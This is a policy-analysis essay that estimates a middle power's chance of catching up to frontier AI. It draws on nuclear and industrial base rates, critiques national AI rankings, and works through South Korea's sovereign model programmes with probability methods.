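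The individual cases are more useful than the total. Taiwan began by licensing American technology, and TSMC then grew by making chips for foreign customers, whose orders paid for each new generation of factories. Samsung and Airbus also sold abroad and could buy much of the technology they lacked. Chinese companies avoided competing on petrol engines, where foreign manufacturers were many decades ahead, and entered the electric vehicle market, where nobody was far ahead. To do something similar in AI, a state would need a new approach that the leaders had neglected, and Leicht doubts that a newcomer would find one first.

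Japan's Fifth Generation project shows the risk of taking a different approach from the rest of the industry. The project met many of its technical goals, including building parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. But ordinary computers became faster and cheaper so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones.

### Which cases resemble frontier AI

Any AI programme belongs to several reference classes. A French one would be a state-led strategic project, a late entry into a market with rich incumbents, and another European attempt at digital independence. Each class has its own success rate, and statistics alone can't settle which to use (the reference-class problem). A broad class includes cases that have little in common with AI, while a narrow class has too few cases to give a reliable rate. Even with ten cases, the number of nuclear projects begun since 1970, three successes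 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% confidence interval.

Nuclear projects resemble frontier AI in their strategic importance and in the outside pressure they attract, but the AI frontier keeps moving, whereas a state that built a copy of the 1945 American bomb today would still become a nuclear power.

A nuclear base rate without a time limit is therefore too high for AI. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) gives the length of each project. The later successes averaged 17 years, with South Africa taking five, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Only two of the 17 projects (12%) would have finished within the four years of funding assumed in the earlier compute example. The United States took three years and the Soviet Union four, and both were superpowers.

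In some ways, AI is easier. A state can download a good model and read published research, whereas a bomb project must obtain uranium or plutonium that other governments guard closely. No treaty yet forbids states from building frontier AI. But open models and published research raise q more than p.

Counts of past attempts also tend to miss failures. Hymans calls all lists of nuclear programmes "quite unreliable", partly because governments still keep the programmes' histories secret. The best-known dataset lists Yugoslavia as having only explored a bomb, although Tito ordered his scientists in 1974 to build one. Hymans suspects that the researchers downgraded the project because it failed. Outsiders learned of Syria's project only in 2007. If three more states launched programmes that failed and went unrecorded, the base rate falls from 10 out of 17 to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

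Some programmes ended for reasons that had little to do with technical ability. Sweden and Switzerland pursued nuclear weapons until the late 1960s and stopped mainly because of domestic disagreement over whether to have them, as Switzer recounts from Narang's book. Hymans does not count either as a dedicated project. Counting both would lower the early record from seven out of seven to seven out of nine, or 78%. Among the later projects, South Korea stopped under American pressure and Israel bombed Syria's reactor. Excluding those two and Iran raises the later record from 30% to three out of seven, or 43%.

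Some of these cases should still count when estimating p for AI. If the United States could stop an AI programme by refusing to sell it chips, then past programmes that outside powers stopped are relevant and should be included. Programmes that governments abandoned for domestic reasons are harder to classify. A government that drops the idea after a feasibility study never seriously tried, but a programme that ends because the government loses an election after spending half the money should count as a failed attempt.

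Advanced chips are probably the closest match to frontier AI. Every few years a leading chipmaker has to develop a new and more expensive manufacturing process, much of the knowledge exists only in its engineers' heads, and a few foreign companies control essential machines. Taiwan and South Korea succeeded with the cooperation of American companies. China has spent heavily in the face of American opposition and has so far fallen short. Airliners are the next closest match, since their makers face similar problems with suppliers and unwritten knowledge, but the technology advances much more slowly. Quaero and the Plan Calcul resemble a European AI programme politically, but their budgets were too small to make them good evidence about a much larger effort.

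Time is again the main difficulty. Samsung needed about nine years to become the largest producer of memory chips, Airbus needed 33 to pass Boeing, and TSMC took about 30 from its founding to reach the lead. Leaving out the Nuri rocket, which had a fixed target, none of the nine civil efforts in the table reached the frontier within five years. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to this record of zero out of nine, which gives a chance of one in eleven, or 9%. This is only a rough guide, because the nine are a selection of famous cases.

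### A range for frontier AI

For a state with patient funding, cooperative suppliers and no deadline, a base rate of 30–60% could be a starting point. This range includes the success rates for nuclear projects since 1970 and for the nuclear record as a whole. If the state has only four or five years, the nuclear and civil records both suggest about 10%. Opposition from the main supplier should lower this further, since only one in ten of the secret nuclear programmes succeeded even without a deadline.

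A reasonable starting estimate for a middle power that seriously tried is a 5–30% chance of catching up, to be adjusted for evidence about the particular state. The lower half of that range is more plausible while the leaders keep advancing, and it overlaps with the 3–12% from the earlier compute example, which also rested on guesses. The upper half becomes more plausible if a treaty halts the leaders, because the target then stops moving.

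These differences are large enough to determine whether a state is giving anything up. In the worked example, where the programme costs $500 billion, the option is worth $130 billion if p is 30% and nothing if p is 10%. A state's negotiators could therefore cite the nuclear projects since 1970 to justify asking for a large payment, and the paying side could cite how few projects of any kind succeeded within five years to justify offering none.

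## What national AI rankings say about a state's odds

National AI rankings are poor evidence of p, a state's chance of reaching the frontier. Most of what goes into them has little to do with building frontier AI, and the way compilers combine the numbers hides the shortages that matter most. A negotiator might still use them to adjust the starting estimate of 5–30% for a particular state, because they are easy to find and cover most of the world. A government that ranks well also has a reason to cite them, since a higher p raises the price of its restraint.

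### How an index is made

A composite index reduces many statistics about a country to a single number. The compilers choose indicators, rescale them to make them comparable, weight them, and add them up. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* does this for 36 countries, using 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars, such as research, the economy and infrastructure.

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain the arithmetic. Each indicator becomes a score between 0 and 100:

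score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The leading country gets 100 and the last gets 0. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the final score is the weighted average of the pillars. If a country's figure is missing, Stanford uses the median of the other countries.

The weights are a matter of judgement. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed a set, and the team took the median. An indicator's share of the total is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight.

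| Indicator | Share of Stanford's total score |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the country's supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet download speed | 3.7% |
| Notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |

A state earns all 4.4 points for a strategy as soon as it has one. Its points for notable models, those Epoch AI considers important enough to track, are proportional to its share of the leader's total. South Korea had five in 2025 and the United States had 50, so South Korea would get a tenth of the available points, or about 0.4, which is a twelfth of what a strategy would earn it.

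### What the compilers set out to measure

Three other rankings are widely cited. The news company Tortoise Media publishes the Global AI Index, one of nine indexes that Puerta Pereira describes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the latest Government AI Readiness Index for Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The International Monetary Fund documents its index in *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*.

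| Index | What it is meant to measure | Countries | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How much AI activity a country has, and its impact | 36 | 42 |
| Tortoise, 2024 | A country's AI capacity, both in total and relative to its size | 83 | 122 |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 195 | 69 |
| IMF, 2023 | How ready a country is to adopt AI | 174 | 28 |

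Tortoise's index comes closest to measuring what a frontier programme needs, because its indicators include access to high-end chips for training and the building of large models. The IMF's index is the furthest from this. It includes indicators such as fixed telephone lines and postal reliability, which are sensible signs of whether businesses could adopt new technology. The IMF states that the index covers adoption rather than leadership in invention, and advises against using it to rank countries.

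These different aims produce very different rankings. In 2025, India came third in Stanford's ranking, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, but 27th in Oxford Insights' index. Stanford's main ranking uses national totals, which favour a country of India's size. In the 2023 data, India had the most citations of AI conference papers, and came second for AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and for social media posts about AI. Oxford Insights gave India 96 out of 100 for its government's capacity to make AI policy, but only 55 for the development and spread of AI in its economy, where 24 other countries scored higher.

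Oxford Insights ranks China eighth overall, six places below France, even though it places China second only to the United States on both AI infrastructure and AI sector development. A score of 49 for the use of AI in public services, well below Uganda's 71, lowers China's overall rank. Iida and colleagues say outsiders have trouble getting data on Chinese government projects, and that China's rank probably understates its abilities.

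### How far behind third place is

A rank also hides the distance between countries.

| Country | Stanford rank, 2025 | Stanford score | Notable models released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 78.60 | 50 |
| China | 2 | 36.95 | 30 |
| India | 3 | 21.59 | 0 or 1 |
| South Korea | 4 | 17.24 | 5 |

The model counts come from Digital Today (2026), which reports that Canada, France and the United Kingdom tied for fourth place with one model each. No country outside the top three therefore had more than one.

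India is 57 points behind the United States but only about four ahead of South Korea. If Stanford still used the weights it published in 2024, India would fall behind South Korea without the 4.4 points it got for having a national strategy. India's rank improved from fourth in 2023 even though its score fell from 25.54. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can significantly alter the order of countries outside the top few.

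Vibrancy scores are also an unreliable guide to a country's distance from the frontier. China's score is 47% of America's, and South Korea's is 47% of China's. Yet Chinese developers are within months of the frontier, while South Korea releases a sixth as many notable models as China. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 in 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). On Arena's chess-style scale, that 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

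The size of the gap also depends on who builds the index. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that a Chinese government institute gives the United States 78.44, almost the same as Stanford does, but gives China 60.49. That puts China about 18 points behind the United States and 20.5 points ahead of the third-ranked country. The institute may have chosen indicators that suit China, but Stanford's choices have a slant too. For example, its data on university courses cover only those taught in English.

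### What happens when the weights change

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the 2023 Tortoise ranking depends on its weights. Tortoise had scored 62 countries on seven criteria, giving the most weight to research (26%) and commercial ventures (24%) and the least to government strategy (4%). Campello and colleagues kept the scores but drew new weights at random many times, then ranked one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws.

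The United States and China stayed first and second in every version of the test, and Singapore stayed third in all but one. The United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, South Korea rose from sixth to fourth, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten. Across the whole list, about three in ten pairs of countries reversed their order from the published ranking.

Random weights are a harsh test because they include cases nobody believes, such as government strategy mattering six times as much as research. When Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's order of importance and varied only the sizes of the weights, the top four countries kept their places. But Canada, fifth in the published ranking, came anywhere from sixth to ninth depending on the method. Moving just one percentage point of weight from the operating environment (regulation and public opinion) to infrastructure made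 Canada and South Korea trade places.

They also found that several criteria overlap. Research scores correlate at about 0.85 with scores for both development and commercial ventures, so a country that is strong in one tends to get credit for the same strength three times. One of their methods reduces this double counting, and Singapore lost third place to South Korea under the strictest version of that method.

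A stable rank shows that a country does well on most of the chosen criteria, whatever their weights, but not that these are the right criteria for estimating p. For example, Singapore's third place is among the most stable results in the study, but the country has no frontier developer.

### Whether the rankings picked out the successful countries

The top ten countries in Tortoise's 2023 ranking were, in order, the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Israel, Germany, Switzerland and Finland. In 2025, the top two produced nearly all the notable models and every model at or close to the frontier. But the United States and China also have the world's two largest economies, so ranking countries by GDP would have predicted this just as well.

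The ranking was much less useful for middle powers, the states whose odds are in doubt. South Korea ranked sixth and became the third-largest producer of notable models, which supports the index. But Singapore ranked third and released at most one. France ranked outside the top ten, although it is home to Mistral. The United Arab Emirates ranked 28th, although Dennis and colleagues soon counted it among the possible future leaders.

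The Emirates then rose to 20th in the 2024 edition, and from 39th to ninth for development, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). Its developers had already released the 2023 models that Fattorini and colleagues credit to it. The ranking appears to have lagged behind the models, although Tortoise also changed its method and added 21 countries in 2024. Oxford Insights was similarly late with China, which it ranked 23rd in 2024, shortly before DeepSeek drew worldwide attention. But its index was then about using AI in public services.

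Some countries rise in the rankings because of promised spending. Saudi Arabia went from 31st to 14th in the 2024 Tortoise index. *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy, makes major progress* (Arab News, 2024) reports that Joe White, who co-wrote the index, said in a presentation that the rise was mainly due to a $40 billion investment the government had said it would make. The money could well raise the country's odds if it arrives, but the index counted it in advance.

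Two years is a short test, and no middle power has reached the frontier, so rankings can't be checked against any successes. On this evidence, a rank between third and tenth is no reason to raise or lower a middle power's p within the starting range. A very low rank is more informative, but few countries ranked 150th would claim to have a chance.

### Adding up inputs that cannot replace each other

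Most indices combine their indicators in a weighted sum, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on any other. Even perfect data would not fix this. In Oxford Insights' index, Estonia ranks 21st and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, ranks 31st. Taiwan is ahead on both infrastructure and the development of its AI sector, but Estonia makes up the difference with excellent digital public services and policy.

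That is reasonable in an index about serving the public. A frontier programme needs chips, money and skilled people at the same time, and a country with hardly any chips can't train a frontier model by publishing more papers. A geometric mean reflects this better than the ordinary, arithmetic mean. For n inputs with equal weights, the two are

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

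Suppose country A has outstanding researchers but very little compute, while country B is average at everything.

| | Research | Talent | Funding | Compute | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 65 | 5 | 60 | 39 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Country A ranks ahead of B on the arithmetic mean but behind it on the geometric mean. The choice of mean also affects what A should do next. Ten more points for either research or compute would raise its arithmetic mean to 62.5. On the geometric mean, the extra research would take A only from 39 to 40, while the extra compute would take it to 51, just ahead of B.

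Changing the formula can reorder a real index too. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries on how responsibly they govern and use AI, reports that switching to geometric averages disturbed the ranks more than any other choice its compilers tested. This was mostly because many countries had zeros on some indicators, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Stanford's rescaling gives a zero to whichever country is last on each indicator, even if that country has a fair amount of what the indicator measures, so Stanford could not simply switch to geometric averages.

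The geometric mean may also be too strict, because inputs can replace each other to some extent. Chinese developers, for example, have partly made up for a shortage of chips with efficient methods and distillation. But if a frontier programme has a hard minimum for compute, the mean may be too lenient, because a country below that minimum will fail however high its other scores are. Neither mean is a probability, so a country that scores 50 does not have a 50% chance of reaching the frontier, or ten times the chance of a country that scores 5.

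### Better uses, and better indicators

The indices do help governments find their own weaknesses. *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper (Mandon 2025), compares each country's IMF score with the score its exports and research would predict. Rwanda, Vietnam and Kazakhstan are among those that do better than expected for their income, and their neighbours could study how they did it.

Adoption scores have little bearing on p, but they may also help in pricing an agreement. A country whose firms and ministries can put AI to work quickly gains more from better access to foreign models, so the same offer of access should lower its reservation price more than that of a poorly prepared country.

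A few direct measures would be more useful than any of the indices for estimating p. One is the largest training run a domestic developer has completed, as a share of the leaders' largest. A completed run is good evidence because the developer must have had the chips, money and engineers at the same time. Another is how many months the best model trained from scratch by a domestic developer trails the frontier, and whether that lag is shrinking. A long lag that shrinks every year is more encouraging than a shorter one that doesn't. A negotiator could also consider the compute the state can count on for several years and the money it has already spent or legally committed.

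Some popular indicators would make an estimate of a state's odds less accurate. South Korea leads the world in AI patents per head, followed by Luxembourg, with China third and the United States fourth. Luxembourg also came first when Stanford adjusted its 2023 ranking for population. Since training a frontier model is no cheaper for a small country, dividing by population makes small, rich countries look much closer to the frontier than they are. Stanford's supercomputer figures are also misleading, because they come from the Top500, a voluntary list that leaves out most of the company data centres where developers train frontier models.

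## Estimating the odds for one state, with South Korea as the example

South Korea released more notable AI models in 2025 than any country except the United States and China, and its government is about to fund what it calls a frontier AI programme. A negotiator could estimate the programme's chance of success by adjusting a base rate, multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it would have to meet, or asking forecasters. The probabilities below illustrate these methods and are not findings about South Korea.

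### The national model project

The government launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams entered, and the government planned to eliminate some at each stage until two remained.

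*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) describes the first two rounds. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, through an extra selection. In August it scored the four remaining teams, giving 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users'. It eliminated Motif, although Motif had the best result on the independent test.

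That test was the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines nine benchmarks of professional work, coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. The scores come from a Korean news report, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026).

| Model | Team leader | Index score | Result in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
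| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first outside the United States and China. But the index was worth only 25 of the 100 points, and the ministry said Motif did somewhat worse on its model's usability and breadth of application. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks, but 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

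On this index, the three surviving models scored only 66–79% as high as Motif 3, which was itself behind the leaders, so none of them can have met the 95% target. Motif 3 would have met it only if the best model in the world had scored below 50. Choosing teams for usefulness makes sense if the aim is to get Korean companies to use Korean AI. For estimating p, the relevant result is that the project dropped the team with the strongest evidence that it could build a very capable model.

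The teams also had very little computing power. Each got about 768 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second half. Renting that many B200s for six months would cost roughly 40 billion won ($30 million). xAI's Colossus had 200 times as many chips in early 2025.

By September the government also had doubts. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already said that the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", and the ministry was reportedly considering whether to hold the final round. On September 29 Bae promised that the project would continue. The next day Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, objected to the government's explanation that the competition had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that the government had lacked a strategy. In October officials traced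 the change in competition to April, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027.

### The frontier programme

A separate programme should start in March 2027. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is expected to go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Companies outside the current contest can apply, so Motif could return.

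Private investors have to match the public money. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that a lawmaker at a parliamentary hearing in October put the whole plan at 16 trillion won ($12 billion), including 11 trillion from private investors. Bae said the ministry had not yet decided whether to set up a special company for it. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2, and *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026) reports that the budget includes 4.6 trillion won for the chips, data and people needed to begin work on a top-tier model.

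Despite its name, the programme aims for a near-frontier system. The vice-minister responsible, Ryu Je-myung, called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies, but said the money could produce something close to China's best models (full interview in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

The planned hardware fits this goal. Even if each new chip matched ten H100s, the government's 10,000 chips would equal 100,000 H100s, a tenth of the minimum assumed in the earlier compute example. Spending the whole 16 trillion won on chips at the same price would buy the equivalent of about 415,000 H100s, a quarter of what OpenAI could use at the end of 2025.

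### What would count as success

People can't estimate the chance of "reaching the frontier" until they agree on how to tell whether it has happened. Suppose South Korea succeeds if, by the end of 2031, a Korean developer has trained a model from scratch that matches the best public model in the world, and then stays within three months of the lead for a year. A looser definition would raise every estimate. For example, the announced programme might have a fair chance if a model close to China's best were enough.

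Since p is the chance of success for a state that seriously tries, it depends on what counts as a serious attempt. Leicht's $500 billion over four years comes to $125 billion a year, or a fifth of South Korea's 2027 budget. All the AI, chip and data centre spending that President Lee Jae Myung announced for 2027, including the new programme, comes to 26 trillion won, or about $19 billion, based on figures in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). A Korean programme might cost less than Leicht's, but the announced spending is still far too small to be a serious attempt. The estimates of p below therefore assume that the government commits much more, and they don't include the chance that it will.

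### Starting from a base rate

The first method takes the success rate of similar past attempts and adjusts it for what is special about the case. Past state programmes suggested about a 10% chance of success for a state with only four or five years.

When nobody has succeeded yet, the observed rate is zero, which is too pessimistic to use as a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, the correction behind the 9% for civil programmes, avoids this. It treats every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, then updates on the record. After s successes in n tries, the chance that the next try succeeds is

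(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes, this is 1/(n + 2). The answer depends entirely on what counts as a try.

| What counts as a try | n | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-scale AI programmes by middle powers | 0 | 50% |
| The nine civil programmes with a moving target | 9 | 9% |
| The 21 national model efforts that CNAS counted | 21 | 4% |

The first count is the most relevant, but 50% is absurd, because it comes only from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. The last count is large enough to outweigh that assumption, but those 21 efforts were not attempts to reach the frontier. Another common version of the rule initially gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 100%. When nobody has succeeded, it puts the chance of success at 0.5/(n + 1), which is 5% after nine failures instead of 9%.

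Adjusting the rate for evidence about South Korea is easiest with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up in a country that will succeed as in one that won't, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. South Korea's record in memory chips and its several capable model developers might justify doubling the odds. Its developers' distance from the leaders, despite years of work on large models, might justify halving them. Halving the odds at the low end of the 4–10% starting range and doubling them at the high end gives a range of about 2–18%.

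This method goes wrong when people count the same strength several times. South Korea has many notable models, a high place in the rankings and a start-up with the world's tenth-best model, but all three partly reflect the same group of good engineers. A negotiator who doubled the odds for each would raise a 10% chance to 47%.

Base rates can also go out of date. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) points out that most research treats the causes of proliferation as constant since 1945, although the technology has become easier to obtain and the treaties are new. Kaplow tests for change by fitting statistical models to a moving window of years. For AI, even a success rate from three years ago may be out of date.

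### Multiplying the conditions for success

The second method lists everything that has to go right and multiplies the probabilities. A frontier programme needs funding that lasts, enough chips, skilled staff, a model that can compete, and the means to stay level afterwards:

p = P(funding) × P(chips) × P(staff) × P(model) × P(staying level)

Each probability after the first must be the chance that a condition is met given that the earlier ones have been. People often estimate each condition on its own instead, which can change the overall odds a lot.

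| Condition | Judged on its own | Given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lasts four years | 60% | 60% |
| Enough chips arrive | 80% | 80% |
| The programme hires and keeps the staff | 50% | 75% |
| It builds a model that matches the best | 10% | 20% |
| It stays level for a year | 50% | 70% |
| All five | 1.2% | 5% |

The probabilities in both columns are guesses, but the direction of the change is reasonable. Researchers are more willing to join a project that already has money and chips, and a team that has caught up once has shown it can work at the leaders' pace. The 20% comes from the earlier assumption that one in five well-equipped developers succeeds.

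The funding estimate is well below 100% because the programme would depend on politics. The public money will come through a new government fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that excess tax revenue from the semiconductor industry will feed this fund, and that the main opposition party wanted to use that revenue to repay government debt instead. Opposition lawmakers have also pressed the ministry for records of who decided on the AI programme. In October, Bae told them that the programme was still at the "ideation" stage and that the ministry had not written minutes for some meetings (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제*).

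Chip revenue also ties the programme's budget to its competitors' budgets. South Korea's chipmakers earn most when AI companies are buying heavily, which is also when the frontier moves fastest. If AI spending collapsed, the leaders might slow down enough for a follower to catch up, but South Korea would have less tax revenue to pay for the attempt. A chain that treats funding and catching up as independent therefore overstates p.

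More often, meeting one condition makes the others more likely, so treating them as independent gives too low an estimate. Suppose each of five conditions has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 3%. Now suppose the country is equally likely to have a competent programme, which meets each condition 80% of the time, or a badly run one, which meets each 20% of the time. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now 16%.

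Chains also tend to push any estimate towards zero. Ten conditions at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%. Someone who splits "enough chips" into export permission, delivery, electricity and cooling, and gives each 80%, lowers the probability of that condition to 41% without learning anything about South Korea. A chain leaves out other ways to succeed. Chinese developers got close to the frontier without "enough" chips by making better use of the chips they had. When Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983, a careful analyst could probably have written a chain that put its chance of leading the industry below 1%.

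One way to check a chain is to change one condition at a time.

| Condition | Plausible range | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lasts | 30–80% | 2.5–6.7% |
| Enough chips | 50–95% | 3.2–6.0% |
| Staff | 50–90% | 3.4–6.0% |
| A model that matches the best | 5–50% | 1.3–12.6% |
| Staying level | 40–90% | 2.9–6.5% |

The estimate multiplies the probabilities of five conditions, so the probability with the widest range relative to its size affects the result most. Here that is the chance that a programme with money, chips and staff builds a model that matches the best. Meta and xAI are reasons to put this chance low, although Moonshot came close with far less computing power, which is a reason to put it higher. Setting all five probabilities to their lowest values gives 0.15% and setting them to their highest gives 31%, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction,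 so a range of about 1–13% is more sensible.

### Asking forecasters

The third method is to ask people who know the subject and combine their answers. It can use knowledge that isn't in any dataset, such as which Korean teams work well together. But *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, warns that human predictions are on average not much better than chance or simple statistical models.

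Nuclear weapons again provide a useful record. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked about 200 assessments that American intelligence agencies made between 1957 and 1966 of which countries intended to get nuclear weapons. About 80% were correct. An assessment counts as correct if it gave odds above 50% to something that happened, or below 50% to something that didn't.

This measure treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The Brier score also takes into account how confident a forecaster was. For N forecasts, with f as the probability given and o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

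Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake makes the score much worse.

In the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, Miller repeats the analysis using Bleek's list of which states pursued weapons.

| | All years | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
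|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assessments | 75.3% | 48.9% | 82.7% |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.381 | 0.147 |

Overall, the agencies did somewhat better than someone who always said 50%. In the first two years they did much worse, mainly because they expected too many countries to want the bomb. Miller concludes that they improved by learning from these mistakes. New spy satellites don't explain the improvement, since they mostly photographed countries other than those where the forecasts got better. Forecasters of national AI programmes are closer to where the agencies were in 1957, because no middle power has yet made a serious attempt they could learn from.

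The agencies' low forecasts were accurate on average, but the agencies were not good at telling one low probability from another. Miller's calibration data include 75 assessments that gave an event a chance of 20% or less. These forecasts averaged about 8%, and about 9% of the events happened. But events the agencies had put at 0% happened 8% of the time (3 out of 36), while those they had put at 20% happened 14% of the time (4 out of 28). The price of a state's restraint can depend on this kind of distinction, as the $60 billion worked example showed.

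Brier scores don't help much here either. If the true chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% will score 0.020 on average, and one who says 10% will score 0.026. Telling the two apart reliably would take dozens of comparable programmes, and there may never be that many.

Most of these assessments were also about what governments wanted, so they are better evidence of how well agencies can predict whether a state will try than whether it will succeed. The agencies made only one testable assessment of South Korea, and it was wrong. About a fifth of all their assessments were too vague to test.

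Some evidence supports choosing specialists for forecasts that look many years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) studied predictions that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders. It isn't obvious whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes.

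The specialists who have spoken publicly about South Korea gave no probabilities. Ryu's "unrealistic" could mean 1% or 10%, and he was talking about a programme with a small fraction of the money a serious attempt would need. He also had a reason to set a target that the government could later say it had met. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, thinks the original 95% goal is getting harder to reach because the leading models keep improving. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what it means by a frontier model and how long it expects to take to build one, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A negotiator who turns these remarks into an estimate of 1–10% is guessing, and should ask for probabilities instead.

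A good question for forecasters would state the date, the test and the size of the programme, such as "If South Korea spends at least $100 billion on a frontier programme by 2030, will one of its models match the world's best by the end of 2031?" Without the "if" clause, forecasters would include the chance that the government never spends the money.

The estimate also depends on how the negotiator combines the answers. If five specialists say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5% but the mean is 7.6%. In the $60 billion example, the option is worth 70 at the median and 122 at the mean, so each side could choose the average that suits it.

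### A range for South Korea

| Method | Illustrative estimate of p | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted base rate | 2–18% | Which past attempts count |
| Chain of conditions | 1–13% | Whether a well-equipped newcomer can match the best model |
| Forecasters | 1–10%, for a much smaller programme | What officials mean by "unrealistic" |

Together, the three methods suggest an illustrative range of 2–15% for p. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on the same few facts about South Korea and the same short history of AI companies. A negotiator who trusted only one method could reasonably choose an estimate outside this range.

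The chance that South Korea will be at the frontier by the end of 2031 is much lower than p, because the government will probably not spend enough. If the chance that it makes a serious attempt is 10%, the overall chance is 0.2–1.5%.

Even the top of the range for p may not give South Korea much to sell. At a cost of $500 billion, the whole range is below the 23.5% at which an attempt becomes worthwhile in the worked example. If the cost were only $60 billion, the option would be worth $10 billion at a p of 2% and $270 billion at 15%.

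A treaty that stopped the leaders would change the estimate more than any new fact about South Korea. The target would then be fixed, so the chance that a well-equipped programme matches the best model might rise from 20% to 70%, and staying level would no longer be a problem. If the other conditions stayed the same, p would be about 25%, just above the threshold. At a cost of $500 billion, the option would be worth about $34 billion, although a halt would probably also change the cost and the prize.

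## How much a model just behind the frontier is worth

South Korea's frontier programme officially aims to build models close to China's best, and few middle powers could afford to aim higher. The price of a state's restraint therefore depends on both the state's odds of reaching the frontier and N, the value of a near-frontier system. If N is close to F, the value of frontier AI, a state loses little by promising never to lead. But even a state with no chance of reaching the frontier may lose a lot if the agreement also bans near-frontier systems.

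The worked example with the $60 billion programme can show both effects. In that example, a near-frontier system provided only 5% of frontier AI's $2,000 billion gain over imports, and a $25 billion programme aimed only at such a system had a 30% chance of success. A team that could reach the frontier could presumably also build a near-frontier system, so suppose the smaller programme has a 40% chance of success in a state whose p is 10%. The table gives each state's loss in billions of dollars.

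| Share of the gain that a near-frontier system provides | Frontier-only ban, p = 10% | Ban on both, p = 10% | Ban on both, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 170 | 5 |
| 40% | 85 | 380 | 215 |
| 89% | 0 | 687 | 509 |

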